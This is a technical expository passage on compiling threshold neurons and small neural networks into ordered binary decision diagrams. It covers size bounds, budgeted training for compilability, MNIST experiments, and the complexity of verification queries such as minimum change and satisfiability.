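Two paths lead to the 1-sink. The path x₁ = +1 leaves x₂ and x₃ free, so it covers four settings. The path x₁ = −1, x₂ = +1, x₃ = +1 covers one more. Together, the paths cover the five settings on which the neuron outputs 1.

### Queries that take one pass

A program can also count these settings without following each path, by working upwards from the sinks. It gives the 1-sink a share of 1 and the 0-sink a share of 0, then gives each other node the average of the shares of the two nodes its edges lead to. Here x₃ gets ½, x₂ gets ¼ and x₁ gets ⅝, which is five of the eight settings. Shih and colleagues note that counting takes time linear in the size of the diagram.

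Counting completions is no harder, because the only change is that at each node whose input is fixed, the program takes the share from the edge for that value instead of averaging. If the final share is exactly 0 or 1, the fixed values determine the output, so the same pass also checks whether they are a sufficient reason.

Shi and colleagues use a similar recurrence to find the minimum change for an input x. Let d(u) be the fewest flips that redirect the path from node u to the sink with the opposite output. It is 0 at that sink and infinite at the other one. At every other node,

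d(u) = min( d(u_keep), 1 + d(u_flip) ),

where u_keep is the end of the edge for x's own value and u_flip is the end of the other edge. Suppose all three inputs of the example neuron are +1, so that the output is 1 and the target is the 0-sink. Then d is 1 at x₃. It is also 1 at x₂, where a single flip leads directly to the 0-sink. At x₁, keeping the value leads to the 1-sink, which has infinite d, and flipping it costs 1 plus the 1 at x₂. The minimum change is therefore 2.

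Unused inputs are easy to find because they don't appear in a reduced diagram. If a node tests an input, its two edges lead to different functions, so some setting of the later inputs gives 1 along one edge and 0 along the other. If the earlier inputs are set to follow a path from the top to that node, flipping the tested input changes the output. For the neuron with weights 3, 1 and 1, the diagram has a single node, for x₁, so x₂ and x₃ are unused.

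Diagrams also make it possible to compare models. A bank might want to know whether a new lending model accepts everyone the old one accepted, which means checking whether the old model's Boolean function implies the new one's. This takes polynomial time if the two diagrams use the same variable order. If the orders differ, the implication test has no polynomial-time method unless P = NP, but testing whether the two functions are equal still takes polynomial time, according to the survey table in *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002).

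Sorting a neuron's weights is enough to find a minimum change, so compiling is unnecessary for that task alone. Compiling helps with counting, finding unused inputs and making comparisons. The procedures that run on the OBDD don't use the weights, so they work on any function that has an OBDD, including that of a whole network.

### Merging what remains

In 2003 Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche published an algorithm that compiles naive Bayes classifiers, and therefore step neurons, into decision diagrams. Shih and colleagues describe a simple version. For each input in turn, it expands every unfinished node on that input, then merges the nodes whose remaining classifiers are equivalent.

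The algorithm relies on a neuron becoming a smaller neuron when some of its inputs are set, with the same weights on the other inputs and a shifted threshold. For example, in the neuron 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52, with 0/1 inputs, the four ways of setting A and B leave four neurons whose only input is C.

| A | B | What remains | Its function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.05C ≥ 0.52 | always 0 |
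| 0 | 1 | −1.05C ≥ −0.43 | not C |
| 1 | 0 | −1.05C ≥ −0.63 | not C |
| 1 | 1 | −1.05C ≥ −1.58 | always 1 |

The two middle rows have different thresholds but the same function, so both paths can lead to a single node for C. The finished diagram has four nodes: one for A, two for B and one for C.

A program can spot such matches without writing out truth tables. The term −1.05C can only be 0 or −1.05, so every threshold above −1.05 and up to 0 gives "not C". The program stores this range with the node and reuses the node whenever it reaches C with a threshold inside the range. It calculates the ranges for earlier inputs from those for later inputs. After A = 1, the remaining condition is 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ −0.63, and any threshold above −1.05 and up to −0.10 would give the same function. *On the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams Representing Threshold Functions* (Hosaka, Takenaga and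 Yajima, 1994) shows that the ranges of different nodes for the same input never overlap, so a program can keep them in a sorted list and search it quickly.

The same reasoning limits the size of the diagram. After i inputs there are at most 2ⁱ paths, and so at most 2ⁱ nodes. The m inputs that are left can form at most 2ᵐ different sums, and the remaining function depends only on which of those sums reach the threshold. The threshold can fall in at most 2ᵐ + 1 places among them, so there are at most that many different functions, and so at most that many nodes. Since i and m add up to n, one of the two limits is always about 2^(n/2) or less. Adding up the levels gives O(2^(n/2)) nodes, and the algorithm takes O(n 2^(n/2)) time. For Boolean functions in general, the limit from the remaining inputs is much weaker, and Hosaka and colleagues cite a worst case of around 2ⁿ/n nodes.

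Shih and colleagues compiled a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. Its diagram has 630 nodes, compared with 65,536 rows in the truth table. Counting levels as above gives a limit of 757 nodes for any neuron with 16 inputs, so this classifier came fairly close to the worst case. That doesn't matter with 16 inputs, because even 757 nodes is small, but with 256 inputs the limit is around 2¹²⁸, or 3 × 10³⁸, nodes, which is far too large to be useful.

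### Small whole-number weights

A much better bound holds when the weights and the threshold are small integers. Let the aggregate weight W be the sum of the absolute values of the threshold and all the weights. Shi and colleagues prove that such a neuron has an OBDD with O(nW) nodes, which a program can build in O(nW) time.

For the proof, let t be the threshold that remains after some of the inputs have values. It starts at T, and each input changes it by at most the absolute value of that input's weight. So t is always a whole number between −W and W, which allows 2W + 1 values. Now draw a table with a row for each position from 1 to n + 1 and a column for each value of t. The cell in row i and column t stands for the neuron

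wᵢxᵢ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t.

With 0/1 inputs, its edge for xᵢ = 0 goes to column t in the next row, and its edge for xᵢ = 1 goes to column t − wᵢ. In the last row no inputs are left and the sum is 0, so a cell there is the 1-sink if t is zero or negative and the 0-sink otherwise. The top node of the diagram is the cell in row 1 and column T. Each cell takes a constant amount of work, and there are (n + 1)(2W + 1) cells, which gives the O(nW) bound. (Shi and colleagues track −t instead, starting from the bias, but the table is the same apart from the signs.)

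W is 9 for the neuron 3A + B + 2C ≥ 3, the 0/1 version of the neuron with weights 3, 1 and 2. Only a few of the cells are used.

| Next input | Thresholds that can remain |
|---|---|
| A | 3 |
| B | 3, 0 |
| C | 3, 2, 0, −1 |
| none | 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −3 |

Two of the eight settings, A alone and B with C, end at 0. The other six each end at a different nonzero value. Three settings end above 0 and five end at 0 or below, so the neuron again outputs 1 for five settings.

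The savings are greater when many weights are equal. A neuron with 20 weights of 1 and a threshold of 10 has 184,756 minimal sufficient reasons when all its inputs are 1, but its reduced diagram has only 110 nodes. This is because the rest of the computation depends only on how many 1s and 0s have been read so far. Ten 1s settle the output at 1, and eleven 0s settle it at 0. Before that, there can be zero to nine 1s and zero to ten 0s, which gives 10 × 11 = 110 nodes.

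The theorem also covers decimals with a fixed number of digits, since multiplying the weights and threshold by a power of ten turns them into whole numbers. The neuron with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 becomes 115A + 95B − 105C ≥ 52, with W = 367. The simpler neuron A + B − C ≥ 1 computes the same function with W = 4. Both have the same reduced diagram of four nodes, so nW can greatly overestimate the final size. But the table can still be large during construction, and each extra digit of precision makes W about ten times larger. The method is therefore pseudo-polynomial, meaning that its running time is bounded by a polynomial in the value of W, not in the number of digits needed to write it.

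### Neurons that resist compilation

Compiling a neuron is NP-hard when its weights have many digits. Shih and colleagues prove this from the PARTITION neuron, whose share of input settings that give 1 depends on whether a list of numbers can be split into two parts with equal sums. If a program could compile every neuron in polynomial time, each diagram would have polynomial size, and one pass over it would count the settings that give 1. Comparing that count with half of 2ⁿ would then solve PARTITION. The O(nW) method is consistent with this result because PARTITION is hard only when the numbers have many digits, and W is then exponentially large.

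For a fixed order of inputs, the obstacle is the size of the diagram. The range method expands each distinct remaining function only once, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes it produces. If every neuron had a small diagram in the order in which its inputs are listed, the method would compile every neuron quickly, and P would equal NP. So if P and NP differ, some neurons have large diagrams in that order. This argument does not show whether a better order would help.

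The order in which a diagram tests the inputs often affects its size. In an example from Hosaka and colleagues, a neuron has six inputs with weights 1, 2, 4, 1, 2, 4 and a threshold of 7. In the listed order, the first three inputs can form any total from 0 to 7. Each total needs a different amount from the last three to reach 7, so no two totals can share a node, and the diagram has eight nodes at that level. If the diagram instead tests the inputs in pairs of equal weight, starting with the two 1s, it stays a few nodes wide. This amounts to adding two three-digit binary numbers, and the diagram only needs to track whether the digits so far are enough. With 40 inputs built in the same way, the listed order needs about a million (2²⁰) nodes at one level, while the paired order is as narrow as before.

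A diagram can test n inputs in n! orders, too many to try them all. Takenaga, Nouzoe and Yajima show in *Size and Variable Ordering of OBDDs Representing Threshold Functions* that the ranking of the weights is not enough to find a good order, so sorting the inputs by weight does not always work.

For some neurons, no good order exists. Hosaka and colleagues prove this without assuming anything about P and NP, using a neuron whose inputs form a grid of k rows and k columns. The weight of the input in row i and column j is

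2^(i−1) + 2^(j+k−1),

so that in binary each weight has one digit marking its row and another marking its column. The threshold is half the sum of all the weights. For k = 2, the weights are 5, 9, 6 and 10 and the threshold is 15.

Whatever the order, at some point the tested inputs first touch half of the rows or half of the columns. Suppose it is the rows. Choose one tested input from each of those k/2 rows and set the other tested inputs to 0. The chosen inputs have 2^(k/2) settings, all with different totals, because each input affects a different row digit. Half of the rows and at least half of the columns are still untouched, so the untested inputs can bring any of these totals to exactly the threshold. For any two different totals, the values that bring the larger one to the threshold give an output of 1, while the same values leave the smaller one below the threshold and give 0. No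 two totals can therefore share a node, and the diagram has at least 2^(k/2) nodes at that level.

Since n is k², this is 2^(√n/2). The bound grows faster than any polynomial, so no program can compile every neuron into an OBDD in polynomial time, even if P = NP, because writing down the result would take too long. For the sizes people use, however, the bound is weak. With 256 inputs it only requires a level of 256 nodes, and it reaches 2⁵⁰ only at 10,000 inputs. Takenaga and colleagues later raised the lower bound to the order of n·2^(cn^(1−ε)), where c is a constant and ε is a small positive number, which brings the exponent much closer to the n/2 of the upper bound. In a doctoral thesis, de Colnet shows that some pseudo-Boolean constraints, the same kind of inequality as a step neuron, have exponential size even as DNNF circuits, a much larger family that includes every OBDD.

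### Rounding the weights

Training produces weights with many digits, but some of those digits may be unnecessary. Shi and colleagues trained their neurons as usual and then, according to Kennedy and colleagues, truncated the weights until the neurons could be compiled.

The O(nW) bound grows about tenfold with each extra digit of precision in the weights. If a neuron has 256 inputs and its largest weight is scaled to 10ᵖ to keep p digits, W can be as large as 257 × 10ᵖ. nW is then about 66,000 × 10ᵖ, which is 660,000 for one digit and 6.6 billion for five. Anyone compiling a neuron therefore has good reason to keep no more digits than the task requires.

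The diagram exactly describes the neuron with shortened weights. The original neuron may behave differently on some inputs, and high accuracy on a test set does not show which ones. Deploying the shortened neuron therefore ensures that the guarantees apply to the system in use. Training a neuron at full precision and then shortening its weights also seems wasteful. An alternative is to train it to have small weights from the start.

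### Approximate diagrams

Another way to keep the diagram small is to accept a few wrong outputs. Chubarian and Turán (2020), in *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, show how to build an OBDD that disagrees with a naive Bayes classifier on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Its size and the time to build it are polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of digits in the weights and 1/ε, so this method can handle long weights, unlike the O(nW) method. They measure the fraction of errors under the input distribution that the classifier implies, but the method also works for other distributions that are simple enough, such as one where all inputs are equally likely.

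The construction starts from the exact table of positions and thresholds but doesn't write it out in full. In any row, a lower remaining threshold makes an output of 1 more likely. Working from the last row upwards, the method keeps only some thresholds, spaced so that the probability of a 1 grows by a factor of about 1 + δ from one to the next. It redirects any edge to a discarded threshold to the next lower one it kept. This can increase the probability by a factor of at most 1 + δ per row, so a δ of about ε/n keeps the total error over n rows within ε.

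The approximate diagram can err only by outputting 1 where the neuron outputs 0, because lowering a threshold can turn a 0 into a 1 but never a 1 into a 0. Its 0 outputs are therefore always right, and so is any sufficient reason for 0 read from it. A sufficient reason for 1 may be wrong, since the neuron may output 0 on some of its completions. The guarantee is much more useful for counting than for questions that depend on one setting.

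A diagram of polynomial size can still be large. If all settings are equally likely, the probabilities in a row can range from 2⁻ⁿ to 1, and covering that range in steps of a factor of 1 + ε/n takes about 0.7n²/ε thresholds. For 256 inputs and an error of 1%, this is around 4.5 million thresholds per row in the worst case.

Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023), in *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, use boosting, a machine learning technique that combines many weak predictors into a strong one. Here each weak predictor is a single input of the neuron. Their algorithm builds a diagram from the top down. At each step it picks the input that is most informative about the outputs still undetermined, tests it at every node of the new level, and merges nodes with similar shares of 1s. It stops when the diagram's error on a given sample of input settings is below ε.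 If the sample contains all 2ⁿ settings and ε is 1/2ⁿ, the diagram is exact.

The diagram's size depends on the neuron's margin ρ, which is the distance from the threshold to the nearest weighted sum, divided by the total absolute weight. An exact diagram has size O((n²/ρ⁴) ln(1/ρ)), with no need to search for a good variable order. A large margin therefore gives a small diagram, but at a margin of 0.01 the 1/ρ⁴ factor in the bound is 10⁸. Building the exact diagram takes at least 2ⁿ steps, because the algorithm has to process every input setting.

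These diagrams are not OBDDs either, because a path may test an input more than once. All nodes at the same depth still test the same input. Allowing repeated tests makes the diagrams smaller but the questions harder to answer. Such a diagram can check the clauses of a logical formula one after another, so even deciding whether any setting of the inputs leads to the 1-sink is NP-hard. Tang and colleagues therefore turn their diagrams into logic circuits and use a SAT solver to answer the questions. They did this for ten small networks that tell handwritten 0s from 1s. The convolutional neurons in these networks take patches of 3 by 3 or 2 by 2 pixels as input, so listing every setting takes little compute. The resulting circuits had 1,595 to 4,963 gates. Circuits from Chan and Darwiche's method had 3,994 to 6,049, even though Tang and colleagues tried 100 random input orders for it and kept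 the smallest diagram. Computing the average minimum change over sample images took 15% to 31% less time with the boosted circuits. The exact version would be infeasible for a neuron with 256 inputs.

### Compilers that can stop early

An anytime algorithm gives a usable result whenever it is stopped, and the result improves the longer it runs. *On Bounding the Behavior of a Neuron* (Borowski and Choi, 2023) applies this idea to sufficient reasons. Its program collects reasons for an output of 1 and reasons for an output of 0. Each new reason settles the output for every setting that contains it, and the settings that no reason covers remain undecided.

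The neuron 3A + B + 2C ≥ 3 has eight input settings. The reason A = 1 fixes the output at 1 for four of them, and the reason A = 0, C = 0 fixes it at 0 for two, so the neuron outputs 1 on at least four and at most six settings. One more reason for each output settles the last two settings and gives the exact count of five.

Since a short reason covers more input settings than a long one, the program looks for short reasons first. It sets the inputs with the largest weights first, and always continues from the partial setting that needs the fewest further inputs to decide the output. Borowski and Choi tried it on a neuron with 784 inputs that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. The neuron outputs 1 on about 4.6 × 10²³⁵ of its roughly 10²³⁶ possible images. In a run that found several hundred thousand reasons, their search gave tighter upper and lower bounds on that number than the depth-first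 search of Marques-Silva and colleagues, which must finish one branch before trying a more promising one. The bounds are correct whenever the program stops, but there is no guarantee of how soon they will be close together, since a neuron may have exponentially many minimal reasons.

A list of reasons is less convenient than an OBDD because the reasons for different decisions can overlap and the list does not support all the fast queries that an OBDD does. *Anytime Compilation of Binary Neurons to OBDDS* (Boyce and Choi, 2025) therefore presents a compiler that produces intermediate OBDDs as it runs, so a user who runs out of time or memory still has a diagram to query.

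## Training a neuron so that it can be compiled

If we truncate a neuron's weights only after training, we don't know in advance how accurate it will be once its diagram is small enough. Kennedy and colleagues instead set a budget B before training and consider only neurons with whole-number weights and an aggregate weight W of at most B. By the O(nW) bound, every such neuron has an OBDD with O(nB) nodes, whatever the training data. With 784 inputs and a budget of 100, the table behind the diagram has at most 785 × 201 cells, or about 158,000. Training then consists of dividing a limited number of units of weight among the inputs and the bias.

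### Why training under a budget is hard

A common measure of fit is the mean squared error, the average of (y − σ(z))² over the training examples, where y is the correct label, z is the weighted sum plus the bias, and σ is the sigmoid. Kennedy and colleagues prove that minimising this error under a budget is NP-hard. They reduce from exact cover by 3-sets, which is NP-complete. In that problem, we are given 3q elements and a list of three-element sets, and must decide whether some q of the sets contain every element exactly once.

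In the reduction, each set becomes an input, and each element becomes a training example with label 1 that has +1 for the sets containing the element and −1 for the others. Another 3q examples have +1 for every input and label 0, and the budget is q. The proof covers only weights of zero or less, and shows that the best neuron uses its whole budget on weights of −1, which means choosing q sets. If c of the chosen sets contain an element, the sum for its example is q − 2c. The average of c over the elements is always 1, and the error is lowest when c is 1 for every element, so that the chosen sets form an exact cover.

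As an example, suppose the elements are the numbers 1 to 6, the sets are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 5}, and the budget is 2. Choosing the first two sets gives every element a sum of 0 and a squared error of 0.25, for a total of 1.5. Choosing {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} covers element 3 twice, with an error of 0.78, and misses element 6, with an error of 0.01, which raises the total to 1.79. The label-0 examples have the same error either way.

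All the numbers in this reduction are small, since the budget is smaller than the number of examples. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on long numbers, unlike that of PARTITION, so even a pseudo-polynomial training method would imply that P = NP.

Kennedy and colleagues remark, without proof, that requiring whole-number weights does not by itself make training NP-hard, and neither does bounding the weights' total. This is true for a step neuron because multiplying the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no output. We can therefore scale fractional weights up until they are whole, or down until they fit any bound, but often we can't do both. Höffgen, Simon and Van Horn (1994) explain in *Robust Trainability of Single Neurons* that if some step neuron classifies every training example correctly, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. They prove that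 if none does, finding the neuron with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard.

The remark is misleading for squared error, because training is hard even without constraints. Síma (2002) proved in *Training a Single Sigmoidal Neuron Is Hard* that even getting close to the lowest squared error of one sigmoid neuron is NP-hard. Kennedy and colleagues call the unconstrained problem convex, which would mean that gradient descent could not get stuck in a poor local minimum. The problem is convex for the log loss, which logistic regression normally minimises, but not for squared error on a sigmoid.

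The log loss is a fairer test of what the constraints do. With only a budget, the problem is convex and therefore easy. Also requiring whole-number weights makes it NP-hard. The exact-cover construction still works because the log loss, too, is lowest when every element has c = 1. Doron-Arad (2025), in *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely*, found a similar jump in difficulty for a network with one hidden neuron that outputs its weighted sum. Fitting it with unrestricted weights is ordinary linear regression, but choosing the weights from a given finite set is NP-hard, again by a reduction from exact cover.

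### Dividing the budget by dynamic programming

Kennedy and colleagues get round the hardness by changing what the training optimises. Squared error and log loss are discriminative measures, which judge only how well the neuron predicts the label from the inputs. Generative training instead fits a probability model of the inputs and the label together. Their model is a restricted naive Bayes classifier, in which each input has a single probability of agreeing with the label, the same for both labels:

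Pr(Y = 1) = σ(b) and Pr(Xᵢ agrees with Y) = σ(wᵢ).

This model, like the naive Bayes classifier for admissions, is a step neuron written in another notation. Its inputs are −1 or +1, and it outputs 1 when b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ 0.

Training looks for the parameters that make the data most probable. The model treats the inputs as independent once the label is known, so the log-likelihood is a sum with a separate term for each parameter. An input that agrees with the label in aᵢ examples and disagrees in dᵢ contributes

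aᵢ ln σ(wᵢ) + dᵢ ln σ(−wᵢ).

Without a budget, the best weight is simply ln(aᵢ/dᵢ). With a budget, the inputs affect each other only through the units they use up, which is the kind of problem that dynamic programming handles well. Let ℓᵢ(u) be the better of the two contributions from wᵢ = u and wᵢ = −u, and let ℓ₀(u) be the same for the bias. Let L(i, s) be the best log-likelihood for the bias and the first i inputs when they use exactly s units. Then

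L(0, s) = ℓ₀(s), and

L(i, s) = the maximum of ℓᵢ(u) + L(i − 1, s − u) over u = 0, …, s.

The table has (n + 1)(B + 1) cells, and each takes at most B + 1 comparisons, so the program runs in O(nB²) time. The highest value in the last row gives the best neuron within the budget.

Kennedy and colleagues work through a dataset of 100 examples with two inputs. The label is 1 in 25 examples and 0 in the other 75. The first input matches the label in 66 examples and the second in 90.

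| Units used | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias only | −69.3 | −56.3 | −62.7 | −79.9 | −101.8 | −125.7 |
| Bias and x₁ | −138.6 | −125.6 | −121.7 | −128.0 | −143.4 | −160.6 |
| Bias, x₁ and x₂ | −207.9 | −180.0 | −167.0 | −158.3 | −154.3 | −156.5 |
| b in the best neuron | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| w₁ in the best neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| w₂ in the best neuron | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

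To fill the cell for the bias and x₁ with two units, the program compares three splits. Giving both units to the bias yields −69.3 − 62.7 = −132.0, and giving both to x₁ yields −80.7 − 69.3 = −150.0. The best split gives one unit to each and yields −65.3 − 56.3 = −121.7 (summed before rounding).

With both inputs, the neuron −1 + x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 0 has the best log-likelihood, −154.3. Using a fifth unit makes the fit worse. The unrestricted weights are −1.10, 0.66 and 2.20, so ordinary rounding finds the same neuron here. The program is more useful when the budget is too small for the rounded weights. With three units, it drops x₁ and keeps the other two weights.

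Every best neuron in the table that uses at least one unit outputs 1 exactly when x₂ = +1. Units beyond the first therefore increase the likelihood without changing any output.

### Finer steps and logistic regression

Whole-number weights allow only a few probabilities of agreement: 50% for a weight of 0, 73.1% for 1, 88.1% for 2 and 95.3% for 3. Kennedy and colleagues therefore also allow multiples of 1/k. With k = 2, for example, a weight of 1.5 gives 81.8%. Training then takes O(n(kB)²) time. Before compiling, they multiply everything by k to get whole numbers again, so the aggregate weight can be as large as kB and the diagram can grow in proportion.

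The program can also approximate an ordinary logistic regression, which is useful because discriminative classifiers usually predict better than generative ones. The regression is trained without constraints, and its weights are then used as the parameters of the restricted naive Bayes model. If logistic regression gives an input a weight of 1.3, the program proceeds as if that input agreed with the label in σ(1.3) = 78.6% of examples. Of all the neurons within the budget, the program finds the one whose distribution is closest to the original's in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

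This criterion is convenient because it can be calculated separately for each input, but it does not directly measure changes in the neuron's decisions. Cutting a weight from 0.5 to 0 produces almost five times as much divergence as cutting one from 3 to 2.5, although both cuts shift the neuron's sum by the same amount.

### Results on handwritten digits

Kennedy and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in black-and-white images of 784 pixels. They trained a neuron for each of the 45 pairs of digits and averaged the results. With purely generative training, accuracy rose towards that of the unrestricted generative model as the budget and k increased. Under the model, each pixel agrees with both labels at the same rate, but some pixels are black in every image, so they always agree with one label and never with the other. The researchers added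 random noise to all the pixels to bring these rates closer together, and chose each pixel's cut-off between black and white to suit the two digits.

Fitting to logistic regression worked better. The plots for these neurons, over budgets of roughly 20 to 150, cover accuracies from about 84% to 98%, compared with about 70% to 85% for the generative ones over similar budgets. Modest budgets and k from 2 to 5 were enough to come close to the original logistic regression.

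They then compiled the neurons and compared them with truncated ones. To truncate, they multiplied the logistic regression weights by powers of two from 4 to 128 and dropped the fractional parts. Their own method, with k from 2 to 7, gave higher accuracy with much smaller diagrams. The plots range from a hundred nodes to a million.

Truncation is a weak baseline, though, because it rounds every weight towards zero, turning 0.9 into 0. When the budget is large enough, the dynamic program gives each weight one of the two nearest multiples of 1/k, usually the nearer one. Rounding to the nearest multiple might therefore achieve much of the same gain, but Kennedy and colleagues did not test it.

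### Distance from the boundary for 4s and 9s

Kennedy and colleagues chose 4 versus 9, one of the harder pairs, for a case study. With k = 2, the neuron has an aggregate weight of 179. Each nonzero weight is at least 1 after scaling, so at least 605 of the 784 pixels have no effect on the output. In one image of a 4, the sufficient reason includes black pixels at the top, where the loop of a 9 would close. They conclude that the neuron has learned simple patterns that separate the training images, not a concept of a digit.

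Compiling can also be used to count the inputs within ε of the decision boundary, which is NP-hard for neurons with long weights. The compilation table records the remaining threshold t, and its absolute value in the last row is the distance from the boundary. Marking an end point as 1 when |t| ≤ ε, instead of when t ≤ 0, gives a diagram of the inputs near the boundary, which can be counted in one pass. For the neuron 3A + B + 2C ≥ 3, t ends at 0 for two of the eight settings and at 1, −1, 2, −2, 3 and −3 for the other six. Half of the settings are therefore within 1 of the boundary, and the average distance is 1.5.

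For 4 versus 9, the average distance over all 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images is 13.35. Flipping a pixel of weight 1 changes the sum by 2, so an image at distance 13 needs seven such flips to change its classification, or fewer if pixels with larger weights are available. The average is exact, but it is a poor measure of how safely the neuron classifies real digits, because it weights all possible images equally and nearly all of them look like random noise. The averages for other pairs range from 8.58 for 6 versus 7 to 17.35 for 1 versus 8, but they are hard to compare because a neuron with larger weights has larger distances even if it makes the same decisions.

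### Other ways to make a model compilable

The size guarantee covers one neuron with binary inputs. For networks, Kennedy and colleagues suggest replacing each trained neuron with a budgeted one, compiling the neurons separately and combining the diagrams. They did not test this, and the combined diagram could be large even if each neuron's diagram is small.

Better compilers may make the budget less necessary for single neurons. *Compilation of Binary Neurons to OBDDs* (2025) reports a compiler based on decision graphs that can handle neurons with over a thousand inputs, compared with dozens for other compilers. It is also possible to learn a diagram directly from the data, without training a neuron. Finding the smallest one is NP-complete, but *Learning Minimum-Size BDDs* (Komusiewicz, Schidler and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact algorithm that is efficient under conditions that include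 a small diagram and data points that differ in few features.

Some researchers limit the number of inputs to each unit instead of the weights. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (2023) describes the Truth Table net, a convolutional network in which each filter has at most nine binary inputs. A filter's truth table therefore has at most 512 rows, so a program can write it out in full and simplify it to a short formula, however many digits the weights have. *A New Interpretable Neural Network-Based Rule Model for Healthcare Decision Making* (2023) turns such formulas into reduced OBDDs. Logic gate networks go further and learn the logic gates directly. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025), a SAT solver efficiently checked such networks for fairness and robustness, though only in initial experiments on simple datasets.

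Brassart and Simon, in *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks* (2025), accept that a large network may never compile. In their tests, compiling a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons took 3.5 seconds on average with 15 inputs and 45 minutes with 25. They therefore train one or more small networks alongside a large one, and only the small networks need to compile into OBDDs. The combined model outputs yes if any of the networks does, so a sufficient reason for a small network to output yes is also one for the combined model.

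They tested this on four datasets, about reoffending, diabetes, survival on the Titanic and income. With one small network, trained before the large one, 75% to 94% of the combined model's yes-answers came with such a guarantee. With three small networks, 87% to 97% did. The combined model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, was at most 0.03 below that of an ordinary neural network.

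An answer can be wrong even when its explanation is guaranteed. A single small network wrongly answered yes in 15% to 32% of the cases where the right answer was no, and the large network could not correct those mistakes. Brassart and Simon reduce these errors by penalising false yes-answers more heavily in training, but too high a penalty produces small networks that almost never answer yes. The guarantee does not cover no-answers, because they also depend on the large network.

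## Whole networks: whether a network ever answers yes, and how few changes flip its answer

One pass through a single step neuron's weights is enough to tell whether it ever outputs 1, because each input has a best value regardless of the other inputs. In a network with even one hidden layer, the same input can raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another, so its best value depends on the other inputs. Deciding whether such a network ever outputs 1 is as hard as SAT.

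### Building a formula from ReLU units

Barceló and colleagues prove this by translating logical formulas, and more generally circuits of logic gates, into ReLU networks that compute the same function. The function relu(z) is the larger of z and 0. When the inputs are 0 or 1, ReLU units can compute the three basic gates, AND, OR and NOT.

| Gate | ReLU version |
|---|---|
| NOT x | relu(1 − x) |
| x₁ AND … AND xₙ | relu(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) |
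| x₁ OR … OR xₙ | relu(1 − relu(1 − x₁ − … − xₙ)) |

If all n inputs to the AND unit are 1, they add up to n, which leaves 1 after the subtraction. Otherwise they add up to at most n − 1, and the unit outputs 0. The OR gate combines the other two gates, since "at least one input is 1" means the same as "not all inputs are 0".

Each unit in a layered network takes input only from the previous layer. When a value is needed beyond the next layer, an extra unit computing relu(x) passes it on unchanged. The last unit is a step neuron that outputs 1 when 2x − 1 ≥ 0. The translation takes polynomial time.

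Many formulas need only one hidden layer. Take

(A ∨ B) ∧ (¬A ∨ C) ∧ (¬B ∨ ¬C).

A clause, meaning one of the bracketed parts, fails only when everything in it is false, and a single ReLU unit can detect that. The three units are

u₁ = relu(1 − A − B), u₂ = relu(A − C) and u₃ = relu(B + C − 1).

The output neuron gives 1 when −u₁ − u₂ − u₃ ≥ 0, which happens only when no clause fails.

| A | B | C | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Output |
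|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The network outputs 1 on the two settings that make the formula true. Setting A to 1 satisfies the first clause, but the second then requires C = 1, which rules out B = 1.

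The same construction works for any formula made of clauses, so a fast test for whether a network ever outputs 1 would also be a fast test for SAT. The question is also in NP, because a single input that gives 1 proves the answer is yes, so it is NP-complete.

Every weight in this network is −1, 0 or 1, so limiting weights to small whole numbers doesn't make networks tractable, though it does for a single neuron. Even a pseudo-polynomial method for networks would imply that P = NP.

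### Constant networks and networks that agree

Deciding whether a network is constant is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because two inputs with different outputs prove that a network isn't constant. It is coNP-hard because deciding whether a formula can never be true reduces to it. If the formula is true when all its variables are 0, the answer is no. Otherwise its network outputs 0 on that input, so the network is constant exactly when the formula is never true.

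An engineer who has compressed a network may want to know whether the new version always gives the same answer as the old one. Deciding this is also coNP-complete. Checking whether a network always outputs 0 is the special case where the other network is one that always outputs 0.

Comparing models can be hard even when each is a single neuron. Two neurons that give inputs A, B and C the weights 3, 5 and 7, but have thresholds 8 and 9, differ only on A = B = 1, C = 0, where the weighted sum is 8. With thresholds 9 and 10 they agree on every input, because no subset of the weights adds up to 9. Deciding whether two neurons agree on every input is therefore as hard as subset sum, but only when the weights have many digits.

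### The fewest flips that change the output

Minimum change is NP-complete for networks. Barceló and colleagues reduce from vertex cover, the problem of choosing at most k nodes of a graph so that every edge touches a chosen node. Each node becomes an input, and each edge between nodes u and v becomes the clause (u ∨ v). The network computes the AND of these clauses, so it outputs 1 exactly when the nodes set to 1 cover every edge. If the graph has an edge, the network outputs 0 when every input is 0. Flipping an input to 1 means choosing that node, so the minimum change from the all-zero input is the size of the smallest cover.

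A small graph shows why ranking the inputs, which works for a single neuron, fails here. A central node V is connected to A, B and C, which are each connected to one other node, A′, B′ and C′ respectively. V has three edges and every other node has at most two, so a ranking would flip V first. The edges A–A′, B–B′ and C–C′ would each still need one of their nodes flipped, for a total of four flips. The best answer flips only A, B and C, which together touch all six edges.

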